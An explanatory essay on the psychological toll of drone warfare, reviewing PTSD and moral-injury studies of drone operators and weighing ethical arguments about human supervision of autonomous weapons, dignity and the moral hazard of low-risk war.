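Drone crews often find killing harder than Grossman's scale predicts. The scale puts anyone who sees the victim only through a device such as a television camera at maximum range, where killing should be easy. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes how drone crews must keep watching the target after a strike and see the bleeding survivors and the bodies, while bomber crews of earlier wars dropped their bombs and flew away. Jesse Kirkpatrick, a military ethicist at George Mason University, calls this a "paradox of distance" in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026). He imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk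 in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening, and who later takes part in killing him.

Researchers have mostly looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain constantly on edge. The U.S. Air Force surveyed its drone operators for a study published in 2014 and again for *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), which included only crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) used questionnaires given to Israeli operators. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the medical and personnel records of enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014.

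| Group | Number of operators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force, 2014 | 1,084 | 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD |
| Israeli Air Force, 2016 | 41 | No sign of clinical PTSD, though 22% had mild depression |
| U.S. Air Force, 2019 | 715 | 6.15% reported symptoms that met the criteria |
| U.S. Army, 2022 | 2,856 | Doctors had diagnosed 3.26%, against 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

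These rates are fairly low. Estimates for American troops returning from deployment are often between 10 and 18 per cent. After adjusting for age, combat experience and other differences, Nelson and colleagues found that drone operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34 per cent lower than other soldiers' (plausible range 20 to 46 per cent).

Each study has weaknesses. The Israeli operators were volunteers who had passed a demanding selection process, and some left the PTSD questionnaires blank. Army doctors screened drone operators for PTSD less often than they screened other soldiers, so they may have missed more cases among the operators. Many Army drone operators also do reconnaissance and never fire a weapon.

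The comparison group also matters. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) quotes a 2023 review that found that drone crews generally had more psychiatric symptoms than crews who fly aboard their aircraft. Both findings can be true, because aircrew may be healthier than soldiers as a whole.

PTSD is also an imperfect measure of what troubles these crews. Doctors developed the diagnosis largely around danger to the patient, and a drone pilot in Nevada is not in danger. Moral injury is a closer fit. It means the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Nobody has established how common it is among drone crews.

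According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), surveyed operators were more likely to meet the symptom criteria if they had been involved in more events in which bystanders died, and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Working 51 hours a week or more also raised the odds. Only about 44 of the 715 operators met the criteria, so the estimates rest on few cases. People who already feel ill may also judge their own past more harshly.

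### New research in 2026

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, reports that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only conduct surveillance. This is plausible but poorly supported. One of the sources cited for the comparison, the study by Nelson and colleagues, put all drone operators in a single category. The review also gives that study's PTSD rate as 8.2 per cent instead of 3.26.

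Ukraine needs its own research on drone operators. For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed Ukrainian veterans who had flown drones. They warn that findings from abroad may not apply to Ukraine, because foreign crews worked in safety and were not defending their own country. One veteran, aged 39, rejected the comparison with a computer game and described flying from his own side's positions into enemy territory: "It felt as though you no longer had legs, but wings."

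Ukrainian first-person-view pilots may follow a target for minutes rather than weeks, and the picture from their own drone ends at impact. They might suffer less from watching the aftermath and more from the danger to themselves and their comrades.

The U.S. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study PTSD, moral injury, burnout and other conditions among drone pilots and the analysts who study their images, with a report due by the end of 2026. The study must compare these pilots and analysts with the crews of conventional combat aircraft and with people who deploy in non-combat flying roles. It could settle part of the dispute about the rates of these conditions, but Congress did not ask how seeing a target affects the decision to strike.

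### Does watching keep people morally engaged?

The research on drone crews shows that people can remain deeply affected by a killing thousands of kilometres away. If bystander deaths and a sense of responsibility cause some of the symptoms, crews do not always see the people on their screens as symbols. This counts against the claim that remote killing is like a video game. That claim can also do harm. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?*, interviewed 11 people partly because they were concerned that it stigmatises pilots who need help.

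But distress does not show good judgement, and none of these studies measured whether operators who watched closely called off more unlawful strikes. An operator may feel terrible afterwards about a strike they never questioned at the time. A low rate of PTSD does not prove indifference either, since a careful operator who refuses doubtful targets may feel little distress. Long exposure could even reduce moral engagement. In the Israeli study, operators with more than three years in the job had about twice the average depression score of newer ones, though both averages were in the normal range.

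A better test would show the same simulated targets to two groups of trained crews, one seeing symbols on a map and the other seeing live video. Researchers could include some targets that had become unlawful and count how many strikes each group stopped. Until then, it is reasonable to expect that seeing people helps operators stop unlawful strikes, as it helped participants refuse orders in Milgram's laboratory, but nobody knows by how much.

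The findings are even harder to apply to a supervisor of many autonomous weapons, who is as physically remote as a drone crew but has little of the crew's familiarity with the target. A crew that watches one man for weeks gets to know him, while a supervisor with ten munitions may see each target for 40 seconds, and some only as a radar signal.

### Should armies spare operators this burden?

Operators who don't watch a strike are spared the distress of having seen it. This is a benefit, because armies have duties towards the people they send to kill. But an operator's pain may be part of taking a death seriously, and a military whose members feel nothing when they kill may kill more often.

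Neither consideration should settle whether to remove the operator. It would be cruel to keep people at a screen just so that somebody suffers. But if supervisors prevent wrongful strikes, the harm to them is a reason to protect them better rather than remove them. Hospitals can offer shorter hours and better support to surgeons distressed by dying patients, and an army can do the same for a drone crew. The American services have tried to separate combat shifts more clearly from home life, to reduce what researchers call "psychological whiplash".

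Removing supervision may not spare everyone from guilt. The soldier who launched the munition could learn a week later that it killed patients and that nobody could have stopped it. Nobody seems to have studied people in that position. They might feel less guilt than a drone pilot because the software found the target, or more because they released something they could not control.

Kirkpatrick warns that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control", though he adds that nobody yet knows whether AI will increase moral injury overall. A supervisor who sees a strike coming, tries to stop it too late and then watches people die carries the burden of supervision but cannot protect anyone. An army should not put people in that role for the sake of appearances.

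### Does a person have a right to a human decision?

Some objections to unsupervised killing apply regardless of how operators feel or how accurate the weapon is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and are not mortal. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro compared killing with a court's judgement, arguing that a sentence would be arbitrary, even if correct, if nobody had considered the particular case. He concluded that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

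Amoroso and Tamburrini argue from the victim's perspective. A person under attack can sometimes appeal to the attacker's humanity, for instance by raising both hands. Everyone targeted by an autonomous weapon loses that possibility before the weapon is launched.

Ordinary war involves little consideration of individuals, which is an obvious difficulty for the dignity argument. Nobody weighs the life of each soldier in a trench before shelling it. A human decision can also be an insult to dignity, as when soldiers massacre people they hate. And if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as the alternative, banning it on principle would result in more deaths among people who also have dignity.

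The argument is strongest for weapons that target people, because a human attacker can change their mind on seeing a surrender or a wound. It is much weaker for a munition that targets radars, though it still matters for the radar's crew. Where the argument applies, supervision is not enough, because a supervisor who fails to press the stop button has not clearly decided that the person targeted should die. The argument instead supports requiring someone to approve each attack, which is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, with enough time and information to refuse.

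### Do wars without risk start more easily?

Heyns also warned that governments may go to war more readily when few of their own people will die. Small Wars Journal lists this among the main ethical questions about drones and calls it moral hazard, an insurance term for taking more risks when someone else bears the losses. Voters may not notice the loss of machines as they do the deaths of soldiers.

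Recent history provides some support for this. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue military operations in Libya without approval under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities. Its reasons included the absence of American ground troops and the low risk of American casualties. The case shows how a government can cite the low risk to its own forces to avoid a political check, but not that the operation would otherwise have stopped.

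Crewed aircraft can produce the same effect. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Taken to its limit, the objection would also count against body armour, which reduces the risk to soldiers too. Lower risk can also make it easier for a country to defend itself or stop a massacre.

The objection also mostly concerns physical distance. A government that can already send remotely piloted drones does not make its pilots any safer by removing them from the decision to fire. Unsupervised weapons could still lower the threshold for war, because an army could launch many more of them than it has people to watch. It would need fewer recruits and could fight for longer without asking much of the public. A law requiring parliament to approve large operations, even when no soldier is at risk, would address that danger more directly than a stop button.
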